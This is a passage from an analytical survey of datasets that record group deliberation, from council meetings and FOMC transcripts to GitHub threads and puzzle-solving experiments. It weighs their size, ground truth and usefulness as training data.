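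Video contains information that even a careful transcript lacks. In one Japanese discussion about what matters most in life, a participant says "money" and looks at the person who asked the question. That person starts to agree before the sentence is finished. Without the video, a reader would have to guess whom the answer was for and why the listener spoke at that moment. Bottona, Penzo and colleagues (2026), in *LLMBERJACK*, give this as one reason findings about spoken groups don't transfer easily to written ones, where people can't talk over each other or exchange glances.

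Removing coughs from a record is harmless for most training purposes, but removing hesitation may not be, because it can show how sure someone was. If Ruth had said "well, I suppose it could, um, be the drain", a tidy record might contain "It could be the drain", and a model could not learn from it that she had doubts.

### Meetings in laboratories and council chambers

Two older collections still supply much of the research data on meetings. The AMI corpus has about 100 hours of recordings. In roughly two thirds of them, four people play the staff of an electronics company: a project manager, a marketing expert, an industrial designer and a user-interface designer. They design a television remote control over a series of meetings. The ICSI corpus has 75 real meetings of research groups at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, totaling about 72 hours. Some of the groups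 were working on the recording project itself and discussed how to make the corpus.

AMI's role play gives each group the same task, so researchers can compare how different groups handled it. What the participants say also determines the design. But nobody builds the remote control, so a participant loses nothing by giving in on the colour of the buttons, and no customer feedback can show that the group chose badly. The ICSI groups had real stakes and a shared history, which makes their arguments more natural but harder for an outsider to follow.

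MeetingBank is larger and covers decisions that affect other people. It contains 1,366 council meetings from six US cities, with the official minutes and transcripts made by speech-recognition software. At 150 words a minute, its 3,579 hours would contain about 43 million tokens. Councillors debate local laws and vote on them in the same meeting, and residents can speak first. But staff and committees have often settled the details by then, and many items pass without discussion.

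| Corpus | Size | Participants | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | About 100 hours | Groups of four, mostly in assigned roles | The design of an imaginary product |
| ICSI | About 72 hours | Research groups, six people on average | Day-to-day research questions |
| MeetingBank | 3,579 hours | City councillors, staff and residents | Local laws and spending |
| TEIDAN | 9.8 hours | Groups of three | Nothing |

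The need to decide seems to affect how people talk. Mori and colleagues gave their groups open questions, such as what single item to take to a desert island, and did not ask them to agree. In one English session, a participant talked for 188 seconds about what matters most in life. The next speaker said "It's interesting" and gave a different opinion for 173 seconds. The researchers describe this pattern as common in the English recordings. The participants were strangers, which may also have made them polite. In either case, a transcript can have several speakers and many opinions but little deliberation, because nobody has to address what the others said.

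### How publicity changed the Federal Reserve's meetings

The transcripts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), show experts arguing about a decision with large consequences. The committee's 19 members first discuss the economy and then the policy they want, although only 12 can vote at any one time. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) studies the 149 meetings that Alan Greenspan chaired between 1987 and 2006. The transcripts contain 5.5 million words, or about 7.3 million tokens.

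The record exists partly by accident. Federal Reserve staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and the members believed that the tapes were later erased. Most members learned that the archives held typed copies only in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts once they were five years old, and it later extended the policy to new ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

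Hansen and colleagues could test this because members thought their words were private until that date, when they learned otherwise. The researchers compared the four years before the change with the four years after, using only the 19 members who were serving when it happened.

| Average per member in the policy discussion | Change after October 1993 |
|---|---|
| Words | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −15.7% |
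| Questions | −29.4% |
| Numbers mentioned | +44.6% |

Members said more in total but spoke less often and asked fewer questions, which suggests they were reading prepared remarks. On the six-part checklist, the transcripts had more cited evidence and fewer replies.

The researchers treat these figures as descriptive. Economic conditions also changed during the period, and so did the editing of the transcripts. For meetings from 1994 on, staff lightly edit the speakers' words and let participants review the result, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials* page. If the editors removed short interjections, the number of statements would fall even if nobody behaved differently.

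Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer and more experienced members at the same meetings. A change in the economy or the editing should affect both groups about equally, but newer members have more reputation to build, so they should react more strongly to publicity. Relative to their experienced colleagues, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics than before when discussing the economy, and they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent when discussing policy.

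So publicity seems to have made newer members better prepared and more cautious. Their colleagues, Greenspan in particular, also became more likely to take up the topics they raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the committee's work probably gained at least as much from preparation as it lost from conformity. But a developer who wants examples of people disagreeing openly would have good reason to prefer the older transcripts.

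Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, report a similar pattern for disagreement. They use an index from other researchers that estimates the amount of dissent in a meeting's language. Its average in the transcripts fell from 0.43 before October 1993 to 0.24 afterwards. Publicity can't be the whole explanation, because the index fell from the early 1980s to the early 2000s, so its average would be lower after any date in that period than before it.

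The minutes, which summarise each meeting without naming who held which view, also reflected the discussion less closely after the change. The correlation between the index in the minutes and in the transcripts fell from 0.81 to 0.66, and was only 0.45 for the years 2008 to 2018. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* left the minutes out of its comparison because they closely reflected the transcripts. That may be true on the whole, but the minutes apparently reflected less well who disagreed and how strongly.

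According to the Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* (2017), the five-year delay in releasing transcripts helps participants speak candidly, and the delay is longer at the Bank of England (eight years) and the Bank of Japan (ten). The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* points out that the FOMC releases a full calendar year of transcripts at a time, so some stay closed for nearly six years. Some persuasion also happens outside the meetings. Hansen and colleagues quote a former governor who recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

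FOMC members make claims about the economy that later turn out right or wrong, so part of their discussion has a ground truth, which court opinions and parliamentary debates mostly lack. Ortiz and Rodrigo tested whether the meetings help to predict economic growth over the following year. Adding an index of disagreement in the minutes to a model based on 123 public data series reduced its forecast error by 4.1%. Adding the committee's own statement of the risks did not help. When the minutes showed more disagreement than the vote did, growth tended to be higher than the public data implied.

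Transcripts were available for only 41 of the 70 forecasts. For those 41, the same index improved the forecasts when it was calculated from the minutes but not when it was calculated from the transcripts. This is surprising because the minutes only summarize the transcripts. The staff who write the minutes may filter out disagreements that don't matter, although 41 forecasts is a small sample. Developers can't assume that the longer record is better for every purpose.

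### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Citizens' assemblies bring together ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, to hear from experts, discuss a question and write recommendations. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a 2018 referendum that changed the constitution. The members' discussions shaped its recommendations, but the public record covers those discussions least. Organisers often broadcast the experts' presentations but keep the small-table conversations private so that people will speak freely.

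A deliberative poll surveys participants before and after a discussion and doesn't require them to agree on anything. The surveys make it unusually valuable as training data because they can capture opening views and changes of mind that people never state aloud. In the *Shaping Our Future* poll of May 2021, 664 young Americans met online in groups of about ten. They rated proposals on electoral reform, climate and economic inequality from 0 to 10 before and after two days of discussion. Software moderated and transcribed the discussions.

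Participants spoke for an average of about three and a half minutes on the first day and four on the second. In total, that is roughly 70 hours of speech, or about 850,000 tokens at 150 words a minute. This is less than a thousandth of the size of Hansard, but it comes with measurements of what each listener thought before and after, which hardly any of Hansard has.

If a participant's rating of a proposal rises from 3 to 7, a developer could search the transcript for the argument that changed it. But the participant had also read briefing papers and heard experts answer questions between the two surveys. Participants in *Shaping Our Future* were volunteers, mostly from colleges, so they may also have been more open to persuasion than most people. Separating the effect of the discussion would require a comparison group that read the briefing papers and heard the experts but didn't talk. Occasional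 short surveys during the discussion would also narrow down when an opinion changed, though frequent questions might make people think differently.

### Groups that decide in writing

Programmers who work on free software often live in different countries and never meet. Many use GitHub, a website that stores a project's code and the discussion about it. Anyone can open an "issue" to report a problem or suggest a change, or a "pull request" to propose specific edits to the code. The people who run the project, its maintainers, decide whether to accept the edits, and someone who objects usually has to persuade them in the same thread. Most of the discussion is written on the site, so nobody needs to transcribe it.

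Kandpal and colleagues collected issues, pull requests and comments since 2011, left out comments by known bots, and obtained about 177 million threads from 19 million projects. They then kept only projects with a suitable open licence, which left 10 million projects and 30.3 million threads. That is more than half of the projects but only 17% of the threads, possibly because the excluded projects had more discussion each or because the researchers removed some threads for other reasons. A final round of filtering left 23.4 million threads with about 10 billion tokens.

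That is roughly 430 tokens per thread. If the other threads are about as long, the 177 million contain around 76 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as the case law in the Common Pile. These threads may be the largest record of people settling questions together.

The average length also suggests that most of it is routine. 430 tokens, or about 320 words, is enough to describe a fault and get the reply "thanks, fixed", but hardly enough for two people to work through a serious disagreement. Many threads correct a spelling mistake, update a version number or never get a reply. The exact share is uncertain and depends on what counts as routine. Even if only one thread in a hundred contained a real dispute, the filtered collection would have about 230,000 such threads and the original one 1.8 million. ICLR's public record of peer review has some 36,000 threads, although these are much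 richer on average. A developer could look for disputes by selecting threads with several participants, many comments and a proposal that changed before the maintainers accepted it.

Wikipedia's editors also settle disputes in writing. Each article has a talk page where they argue about its content. The Common Pile includes these pages, but only the latest version of each, so deleted comments are missing. Editors traditionally indent a reply below the comment it answers, and converting the page to plain text can remove the indentation that links the two.

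Debates about whether to delete an article are better organised. Editors write "keep" or "delete" and give a reason, normally over about a week. An experienced editor who took no part then closes the debate and is supposed to weigh the arguments against Wikipedia's policies instead of counting votes. There are hundreds of thousands of these debates, each with labelled opinions and a resolution. But they are nearly all about the same question, whether sources such as newspapers have written enough about the subject, and the reasons are often just a link to a policy.

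Groups that set technical standards have longer arguments. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the rules that computers use to communicate online, discusses its drafts on public mailing lists. The chair of a working group judges whether there is "rough consensus" instead of holding a majority vote. Rough consensus means that the group has considered and answered the objections, even if it has not satisfied everyone who raised them. The outcome therefore depends more on the quality of replies than it does in most other institutions. In principle, one person with a good objection can hold up a draft that a hundred others support.

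The Python programming language has a similar process, and the Common Pile includes its written proposals, though there are only 655. A proposal can have a section on rejected ideas and the reasons for rejecting them, and its header can link to the discussion and the final decision. The proposals are justifications, like court opinions, but readers can trace them back to the earlier argument.

Chat logs are much less orderly. The Common Pile includes logs from the public chat channels of Ubuntu, a free operating system, from 2004 to March 2025. Each document covers one day in one channel, and together the documents contain about 1.3 billion tokens. Several conversations may run through a channel at once, and people often don't say whom they are answering. Much of the chat is technical support, but Ubuntu's teams have also held meetings there, where a bot announced the results of votes. Kandpal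 and colleagues removed messages from known bots, which probably deleted some of those results.

A small test by Bottona and colleagues suggests that reply links help people follow group discussions. Four people built natural group conversations from branching discussions written by a language model. Some could see the branches, while others saw only a flat list of messages and jumped between branches more often. Two evaluators compared the resulting conversations in pairs. They judged those made with visible branches more natural 66% of the time, and those made from the flat list more natural 28% of the time. If people who can see every message have trouble following a discussion without reply links, a model trained on unsorted chat will probably have the same difficulty.

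### One thread on the six-part checklist

In an invented example, Priya opens an issue because a program that records rainfall shows too much rain on the day in October when the clocks go back. She thinks it counts the repeated hour twice. Daniel replies that her rain gauge is probably sending each reading twice. Priya posts the gauge's log, in which every reading appears once. Daniel writes "You're right, it's the clock" and proposes a change to the code. Mei, a maintainer, objects that his change would break the program for people whose gauges use universal time. Daniel revises it, the automatic tests pass, and Mei accepts it. The following October, the total is correct.

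| Part | In the thread | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opening views | Priya's first post and Daniel's first reply | Daniel's view before he read Priya's |
| Replies | Every comment, with its author and time | Links to the comment answered, unless the writer quotes it |
| Evidence | The log and the code | Files stored on other websites |
| Changes of mind | Daniel's "You're right" and his revised code | Changes that nobody mentions |
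| Resolution | Mei accepts the change | Her reasons, if she only presses the button |
| Ground truth | The tests, and the correct total a year later | Cases that nobody tested |

Apart from the orchard, this is the first type of record that can fill all six rows, and the last row distinguishes it from peer review. Whether a program gives the right total doesn't depend on what Priya and Daniel think. Many other threads have no such answer. If they had argued about whether to show rainfall in millimetres or inches, the tests would have passed either way.

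Kandpal and colleagues' source does not include edits, so each comment appears as its author first posted it. This is useful here because the dataset would still contain Daniel's mistake even if he later rewrote his first reply to hide it. Removing bots, however, loses useful information. On many projects, a bot posts the test results, and without its comments the thread shows that Mei accepted the change but not that it worked. Her acceptance is an action on the website, not a comment, so a developer should check that the dataset records it.

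### Why company meetings are missing

Companies probably hold more meetings than all these institutions combined, and software now transcribes many of them. Almost none of the transcripts are public, mainly because of confidentiality. A meeting about a new product may include prices, customers' names, legal advice and remarks about colleagues. Removing names would not be enough, because the product plan may also be confidential. Employees might also ask fewer questions if they expected outsiders to read the transcript, as the FOMC's experience suggests.

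The best-known exception is a set of hundreds of thousands of emails from employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. US regulators published the emails after the collapse, and researchers have used them ever since. The employees had not agreed to this, and a company under investigation is hardly typical.

It is unclear whether AI developers bought or licensed private meeting transcripts in 2025 and 2026. Buyers and sellers have little reason to announce such deals. Owning the files also wouldn't be enough to sell them, because meetings may include clients and contractors, and the law in some places requires everyone's consent to a recording. A lawsuit filed in California in August 2025 accuses Otter.ai, which makes transcription software, of recording people in meetings without their consent and using the recordings to train its systems. The case concerns meetings that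 Otter.ai transcribed itself, so it isn't evidence that developers are buying transcripts from others.

Researchers can get consent if they ask for it in advance. The English speakers in TEIDAN signed a form that allowed the researchers to publish, transfer or license the recordings for research on speech and dialogue systems. Each person could refuse to let them redistribute the video or all of the recordings. The English part of the collection contains just over six hours of conversation between strangers about desert islands, travel and what matters in life. A company could offer its staff the same choice for meetings that no longer contain secrets, such as those about a product it has already launched. By then it might also know whether the product had sold, which would give the record a ground truth. The AMI meetings lack one because the remote control they discuss was imaginary.

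## Group experiments in which the right answer is known

Researchers who run experiments can give a group a question with a known answer, so they can check its decision immediately, whereas a company has to wait for its sales figures. They can also measure whether talking helped by asking each person for an answer before and after the discussion. Parliaments, courts and councils almost never record the right answer together with each person's answers before and after discussion. The corpora that do are tiny, and most of them are about puzzles.

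### The card task

The best-known of these corpora, DeliData, uses the Wason card selection task, a puzzle from the psychology of reasoning. Participants see four cards showing, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. A common mistake is to choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

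Each group went through three steps:

1. Every member solved the task alone and submitted an answer.
2. The members discussed it in a chat window, ideally for five to seven minutes.
3. Every member submitted a revised answer, which could differ from the others'.

*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) contains 500 of these dialogues from 1,579 people, mostly paid crowd workers. The 14,003 utterances total about 120,000 words, or 160,000 tokens. The platform also logged when people clicked on a card, so readers can find changes of mind that nobody mentioned in the chat.

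The share of people with exactly the right answer rose from 11% to 33%. On a finer scale that gives 0.25 points for each card handled correctly, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.72, and 318 groups (64%) improved. This scale gives wrong answers a lot of credit. Choosing A and 4 scores 0.5, the same as the average for someone who tosses a coin for each card, so most people started out little better than guessing.

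In 43.8% of the groups where somebody finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it, so the groups did more than copy their best member. But when exactly one member started with the right answer, that person convinced at least one other in only 35% of the discussions. In 4% of all dialogues, the group talked someone out of a correct answer.

Some of the improvement may have come from having a second try, because there was no comparison group that tried again without discussion. But groups of three or more gained more than pairs (0.139 against 0.096 on the finer scale), which suggests that the discussion itself helped.

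### Gain over the average member and over a vote

Suppose Ruth, Imran and Tomasz from the orchard try the card task.

| | Before | Score | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A, 4 | 0.50 | A, 7 | 1.00 |
| Imran | A | 0.75 | A, 7 | 1.00 |
| Tomasz | A, 4 | 0.50 | A, 4, 7 | 0.75 |
| Average member | | 0.58 | | 0.92 |
| Majority vote | A, 4 | 0.50 | A, 7 | 1.00 |

DeliData defines the gain as the average score after discussion minus the average before it, which here is 0.92 − 0.58, or about 0.33. A vote before the discussion would have chosen A and 4 and scored 0.50. After the discussion, the average member scored 0.42 higher than that vote, and a second vote would have scored 0.50 higher.

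The two comparisons can give different results. If two members had started with A and 7 and the third with A and 4, their average score would have been 0.83. If discussion had then persuaded the third member, the group would show a gain of 0.17 over its average member but none over a vote, which would already have given the right answer. A developer who wants examples of useful discussion should check both figures, because selecting groups by their gain over the average member alone would include those in which the majority simply prevailed.

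This matters less for DeliData, because voting could rarely have produced the improvement there. If 11% of people start with the right answer and their answers are independent, two or more members of a three-person group will have it only about 3% of the time.

### Chess puzzles and street views

*DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three steps to chess. Groups averaging 3.4 people tried to choose the best of five moves in each of three puzzles. Stockfish, a chess program, ranked the moves, and a choice scored 1 if it was the best, 1/2 if it was the second best, 1/3 if it was the third best and so on. The corpus has 107 dialogues with 7,667 utterances. Each dialogue covers three puzzles, so the corpus contains 321 separate discussions.

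The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552 after discussion. Choosing at random would give about 0.457, so these players, whom the researchers had screened only for basic competence, also started close to chance. The score rose in 157 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114, more than a third of the total.

Because the record has everyone's answers from both stages, it shows how groups gained and lost:

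- In 52 discussions, only a minority had chosen the best move at first, but it became the group's most common answer.
- In 11, nobody had chosen the best move at first and it still became the most common answer.
- In 60, somebody had started with the best move but the group ended up favouring another.

Growing agreement was a poor sign of success. Among the discussions in which more people came to share the most common answer, the score rose in 143 and fell in 102. If a corpus recorded only consensus, all of these discussions would look like successes.

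In 19 discussions, the group's final choice was better than any member's initial answer, though it wasn't always the best move. These discussions tended to be longer, with more reasoning, more tentative statements such as "I think" or "maybe", and less agreement. Zhu and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because there are so few cases, but it is still a reason to keep the hesitations that official transcripts often remove.

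StreetCrowd is an online game in which players explore a place through street-level photographs, mark their own guesses on a map, and then agree on a team guess in a chat. The score is the distance from the true location. *Conversational Markers of Constructive Discussions* (Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2016) analysed 1,450 games. The team beat its best member in 36% of them, which no method of picking one member's guess could have done. It did worse than its average member in 32% of games and worse than its worst member in 17%.

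The game also recorded every movement of the team's marker during the chat. Successful teams moved closer to the right place as they talked, while unsuccessful ones moved away from it. But StreetCrowd doesn't record what each person believed at the end, so a player who gave in to end the game looks the same as one who was persuaded. Access to the data is also uncertain, because the researchers announced a public release but Karadzhov and colleagues list the data as unavailable.

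### When the players are opponents

In the board game The Settlers of Catan, players trade resources while competing to win. *Discourse Structure and Dialogue Acts in Multiparty Dialogue*, by Asher, Hunter and colleagues, describes a corpus of chats they collected from an online version of the game. The first full release has 36 games with 9,160 turns. A later release from IRIT, the research institute in Toulouse behind the corpus, has 45 games.

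The game log records each player's hidden resources, so many individual statements can be checked against it. In one exchange, a player asks whether anyone has ore, and an opponent who holds two pieces replies "nope sorry". Few other records let a developer label a lie without guessing. However, the players have no shared question with a right answer, and winning doesn't show that a player argued well.

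The corpus also has unusually detailed reply links. Annotators marked which earlier remark each remark responds to. A program that always chose the previous remark was right only about 60% of the time.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The experiments described so far gave every group member the same puzzle. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) instead studied people who had to rely on others for the facts. Its 19 participants, recruited at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates from the university's debate team.

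Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge saw the question, both answers, the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted, but not the rest of the story. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be right and either ended the debate or asked for another round.

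For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the right answer half the time. The adviser could write twice as much per turn, which kept the total amount of argument in each round the same.

| Format | Transcripts | Judge chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% |

The difference is only just statistically significant, and the researchers introduced the single adviser partway through the study. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all the mistakes made with an adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest one. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence, which may be why having an opponent helps.

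Another 163 transcripts, which bring the total to 413, have GPT-4 as debater or adviser. Judges were right 78% of the time when it debated and 80% when it advised, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was a 2023 model that repeated quotations and argued poorly for wrong answers, so these results don't indicate how current models would perform.

At about 1,000 words each, the 154 human debates contain only around 200,000 tokens. Their main value for training is the judge's stated probabilities, which show how much each round changed the judge's mind and whether it moved towards the right answer. The scoring rule encouraged judges to report these honestly and heavily penalised confidence in a wrong answer. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. After two extra rounds, a judge who gave the right answer 90%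 scored −0.25, and one who gave it 10% scored −3.42.

Even here, the ground truth is imperfect. Debaters rated the official answer as arguable in 10% of cases and as probably or definitely wrong in another 3%.

| Corpus | Views before | Views after | Standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeliData | Each member's answer | Each member's answer | Logic |
| DeliChess | Each member's move | Each member's move | A chess program's ranking |
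| StreetCrowd | Each member's guess | The team's guess only | Distance from the true place |
| Settlers of Catan | None | None | Hidden cards, for some statements |
| Human debates | The judge's probabilities | The judge's probabilities | The question writer's answer |

Nearly all of this material is in English. *Multilingual Argumentative Deliberation* (2026) adds German, Italian and Polish, but has only eight conversations. In these, groups of two or three people rank objects by how useful they are for survival.

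### What a new record costs

The published pay rates allow a rough estimate of what more records like these would cost. It rests on the following assumptions:

- Crowd workers on the card task receive £1.60 each, plus £0.80 for a right answer, which 32% of them give. Chess players receive £5.
- Researchers discard one session for every three they keep, as happened with DeliData (160 discarded, 482 kept), and pay everyone anyway.
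- Annotation costs what it did for DeliChess, where annotators earned £13.45 an hour and labelled two dialogues in 57 minutes. That is about 9p per utterance.
- Typed chat needs no transcription. For speech, a transcriber at the same hourly rate needs five hours per recorded hour. This is a guess, and the true figure depends on how much people talk over each other.

| Cost of one usable session | Card task, typed | Chess, typed | Chess, spoken |
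|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3.17 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Minutes | 8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Participants' pay | £5.88 | £17.05 | £17.05 |
| Pay for discarded sessions | £1.95 | £5.66 | £5.66 |
| Transcription | None | None | £21.07 |
| Annotation | £2.46 | £6.39 | £6.39 |
| Total | £10.29 | £29.10 | £50.17 |
| Total per problem discussed | £10.29 | £9.70 | £16.72 |

A typed discussion of one problem therefore costs about £10, and 10,000 of them would cost about £100,000. The estimate leaves out platform fees, screening, annotators' training and researchers' salaries, which could easily exceed everything in the table. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to go from their first pilots to final results. The estimate for spoken discussions is probably too low, because people say more than they type and annotators would have more to read.

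Using a language model for annotation would save less than a quarter of the cost of the typed sessions, and the labels would differ from a human annotator's. When Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash label the whole chess corpus, it matched the human annotator on all three labels for only 35.5% of utterances. Making the task enjoyable could save more. *When confidence and competence collide* (2017) reports that StreetCrowd attracted over 5,800 players and nearly 12,600 team games in about a year, and that its designers deliberately avoided paying people to play.

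Hiring experts would add much more to the price than transcription would. Four specialists discussing a research question for two hours at £60 an hour each would cost £480 before annotation, nearly fifty times as much as a card-task discussion.

### A procedure for collecting debates

Liu and colleagues, whose schema joins dialogue, evidence and verdicts, also describe how to collect all three. Their protocol covers debates between people, between models, and between a person and a model. As a procedure, it looks like this:

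1. Obtain informed consent. Tell people if their opponent is a language model.
2. Record the question, the format and each participant's role. If a model takes part, also record which model it is, its prompts, any word limit, and whether it speaks or writes. Restrict people and models to the same fixed set of evidence, since a model with internet search would have a large advantage.
3. Record the debate and transcribe it with software that copes with the speakers' accents and dialects. Note interruptions, departures from the format, and where the recording came from.
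4. Collect the evidence. Human debaters cite it as they speak and hand over the original documents or excerpts, with source and date, even if no opponent asked to see them. Models cite evidence where appropriate and disclose it when an opponent asks.
5. Ask the judge for a winner and written reasons, preferably with reference to a set of criteria. The judge should rely only on the evidence presented, but researchers should still record the judge's expertise.

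The result would be much more useful if researchers followed the New York experiment in asking the judge for probabilities before the debate and after every round, and in including some questions with known answers. Asking for probabilities adds perhaps a minute per round. Using questions with known answers limits what people can debate, but it would show how often a judge's well-written reasons support the wrong side.

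### How far puzzles resemble real disputes

All 500 discussions in DeliData are about the same puzzle. A model trained on them could learn to choose the vowel and the odd number and score perfectly without learning anything about discussion. The puzzle was probably in most models' pretraining data too. *Any Other Thoughts, Hedgehog?* (2024) describes a random split of the corpus into 300 groups for training, 100 for development and 100 for testing. This split can't reveal the problem because the test groups have the same task as the training groups. DeliChess has 24 positions and StreetCrowd has 70 locations, which is better but still few.

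A puzzle with a short answer also lacks much of what makes a policy dispute difficult. Once someone explains why the 7 matters, the others can check the logic. Councillors who disagree about a housing plan may have different facts, values and interests, and no remark can settle all three. The chess players were given five options, whereas a council often has to come up with its own. A crowd worker loses nothing by abandoning a wrong answer and may earn a bonus, while a politician who does the same may lose an election.

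The debates about stories are closer to law and research, because the debaters must find evidence in a long source and present it to someone who hasn't read it. But the source contains the whole answer, and the debaters needed to quote only 3.5% of the text on average. A scientist's judgment may rest on years of experience that no passage captures. The judges also began with almost no opinion. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on political or ethical questions, where people start with strong views.

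Some evidence suggests that the patterns of discussion carry over to other tasks. Karadzhov and colleagues trained a program to label utterances in DeliData by their role, such as giving a reason or proposing a solution, then tested it on discussions in which groups tried to spot deepfakes. It still recognised reasoning fairly well but was nearly useless for proposed solutions, which look quite different in the two tasks. Recognising a reason is also much easier than giving a good one, and the test covered only 110 utterances.

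Questions whose answers become known later would be a useful middle ground. Before another laboratory repeats an experiment, a group of scientists could discuss whether the published result will hold up. A group of councillors could predict what a housing plan will do to rents within two years. Researchers could record each person's estimate before and after the discussion, as in DeliData, and add the answer once it is known. This would provide ground truth only for the factual part of the dispute, and the councillors would still have to decide how much they valued lower rents.

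## How much exists and in which fields

The group experiments produced the most complete records described so far, but some of the smallest datasets. DeliData has about 160,000 tokens, while the case law in the Common Pile has 19.4 billion, roughly 120,000 times as many. But most of those court opinions have a single voice and no ground truth. Whether deliberation records are scarce depends on which records a developer counts and which stage of training they are for.

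### Converting the sizes

Published sizes come in hours, words, gigabytes or numbers of reviews. The conversions below assume that a token is 0.75 English words or four bytes of text, and that people speak 150 words a minute.

LAION-Debate has 2,700 hours of recordings. At 150 words a minute, that comes to 24.3 million words, or 32.4 million tokens at 0.75 words per token. The speaking rate seems about right for ordinary speech. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues transcribed more than 470,000 hours of YouTube videos into 21.5 gigabytes of text, which works out at about 143 words a minute. Debaters speak faster. The 200 recorded speeches in *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (2019) average 833 tokens in about four minutes, or 208 a minute, although that count probably includes punctuation marks. LAION-Debate's total could therefore be a quarter higher.

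The opinions in Pile of Law contain 10.2 billion words, or 13.6 billion tokens at 0.75 words per token. Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on 36 trillion tokens, so the opinions would make up 0.04% of that total. *Debatebench* assumes 1.5 tokens per word, which gives 15.3 billion tokens, and *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) assumes 0.8 words per token, which gives 12.8 billion. The share still rounds to 0.04% at either rate.

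Zhang and colleagues report that most reviews in the peer-review dataset *Re²* have between 300 and 1,100 tokens. At the midpoint of 700, its 70,668 reviews contain about 49 million tokens, with a plausible range of 21 to 78 million. Including the papers under review, at 6,000 to 16,000 tokens each, would make the dataset about five times as large without adding any deliberation.

Published totals can also be wrong. *Debatebench* lists 884,395 words in about 36 hours of debate, which would require speakers to average 409 words a minute. It also lists 256 speeches averaging 11,904 words each, which would total about three million words. The table below omits *Debatebench* because of these inconsistencies.

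| Starting figure | Conversion to tokens | Corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Gigabytes | ÷ 4 bytes | StackExchange (89.7), case law (77.5), GitHub (40.4), Hansard (9.6) |
| Words | ÷ 0.75 | Congressional hearings (1.01 billion), ParlaMint (over 1 billion), FOMC (5.5 million), Intelligence Squared (1.38 million), DeliData (120,000) |
| Time | Minutes × 150 ÷ 0.75 | Oral arguments (3.2 million minutes), MeetingBank (3,579 hours), LAION-Debate (2,700 hours) |
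| Number of texts | × average length in tokens | OpenDebateEvidence (756,178 × 1,318), SAD (722,812 × 120), Winning Arguments (293,297 × 120), Re² (70,668 × 700) |

### The main corpora compared

StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, mostly about technical subjects, and the Common Pile includes 31 million of its threads. The congressional hearings come from Pile of Law, which keeps them separate from other government documents. Like SAD, Winning Arguments draws on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, but it marks which replies earned a delta. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024), a survey, lists Winning Arguments as having 3,051 conversations. The utterances in Winning Arguments are assumed here to be as long as those in SAD.

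The column for disputes counts only those with opposed voices and a recorded resolution. Every figure marked "est." is an estimate.

| Corpus | Field and language | Tokens | Disputes | Voices | Resolution | Ground truth | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Mostly technical; English | 22.4 billion (est.) | 310,000 (est.) | Varies | Answer accepted by the asker | Sometimes, if a fix works | Reuse with credit, same licence |
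| Case law in the Common Pile | US law; English | 19.4 billion (est.) | 135,000 (est.) | Usually 1 | Judgment | None | Public domain |
| GitHub threads | Software; English | 10.1 billion (est.) | 230,000 (est.) | Varies | Change accepted or closed | Sometimes, from tests | Open licences |
| Hansard | UK politics; English | 2.4 billion (est.) | 25,000 (est.) | Many | Votes by name | None | Open Parliament Licence |
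| Congressional hearings | US politics; English | 1.35 billion (est.) | Almost none | Several | Rare | None | Public record |
| ParlaMint | Politics; many European languages | Over 1.3 billion (est.) | Unknown | Many | Seldom attached | None | Reuse with credit |
| OpenDebateEvidence | Competitive debate; English | 1 billion (est.) | 0 | 1 | None | None | Public; relies on fair use |
| Oral arguments on CourtListener | US law; English | 640 million (est.) | 96,000 (est.) | Lawyers and court judges | In a separate decision | None | Public record |
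| SAD | General; English | 87 million (est.) | 0 | 2 or more | Only votes on comments | None | Academic, non-commercial |
| Re² reviews | Machine learning; English | 49 million (est.) | 14,830 | Authors, 3 or 4 reviewers | Decision | None | Vary by conference |
| MeetingBank | City politics; English | 43 million (est.) | 1,366 (est.) | Many | Votes | None | Public download |
| Winning Arguments | General; English | 35 million (est.) | 3,051 | About 11 or more | Deltas | None | Public download |
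| LAION-Debate | General; mainly English | 32 million (est.) | 0 | Several | None | None | Access on request |
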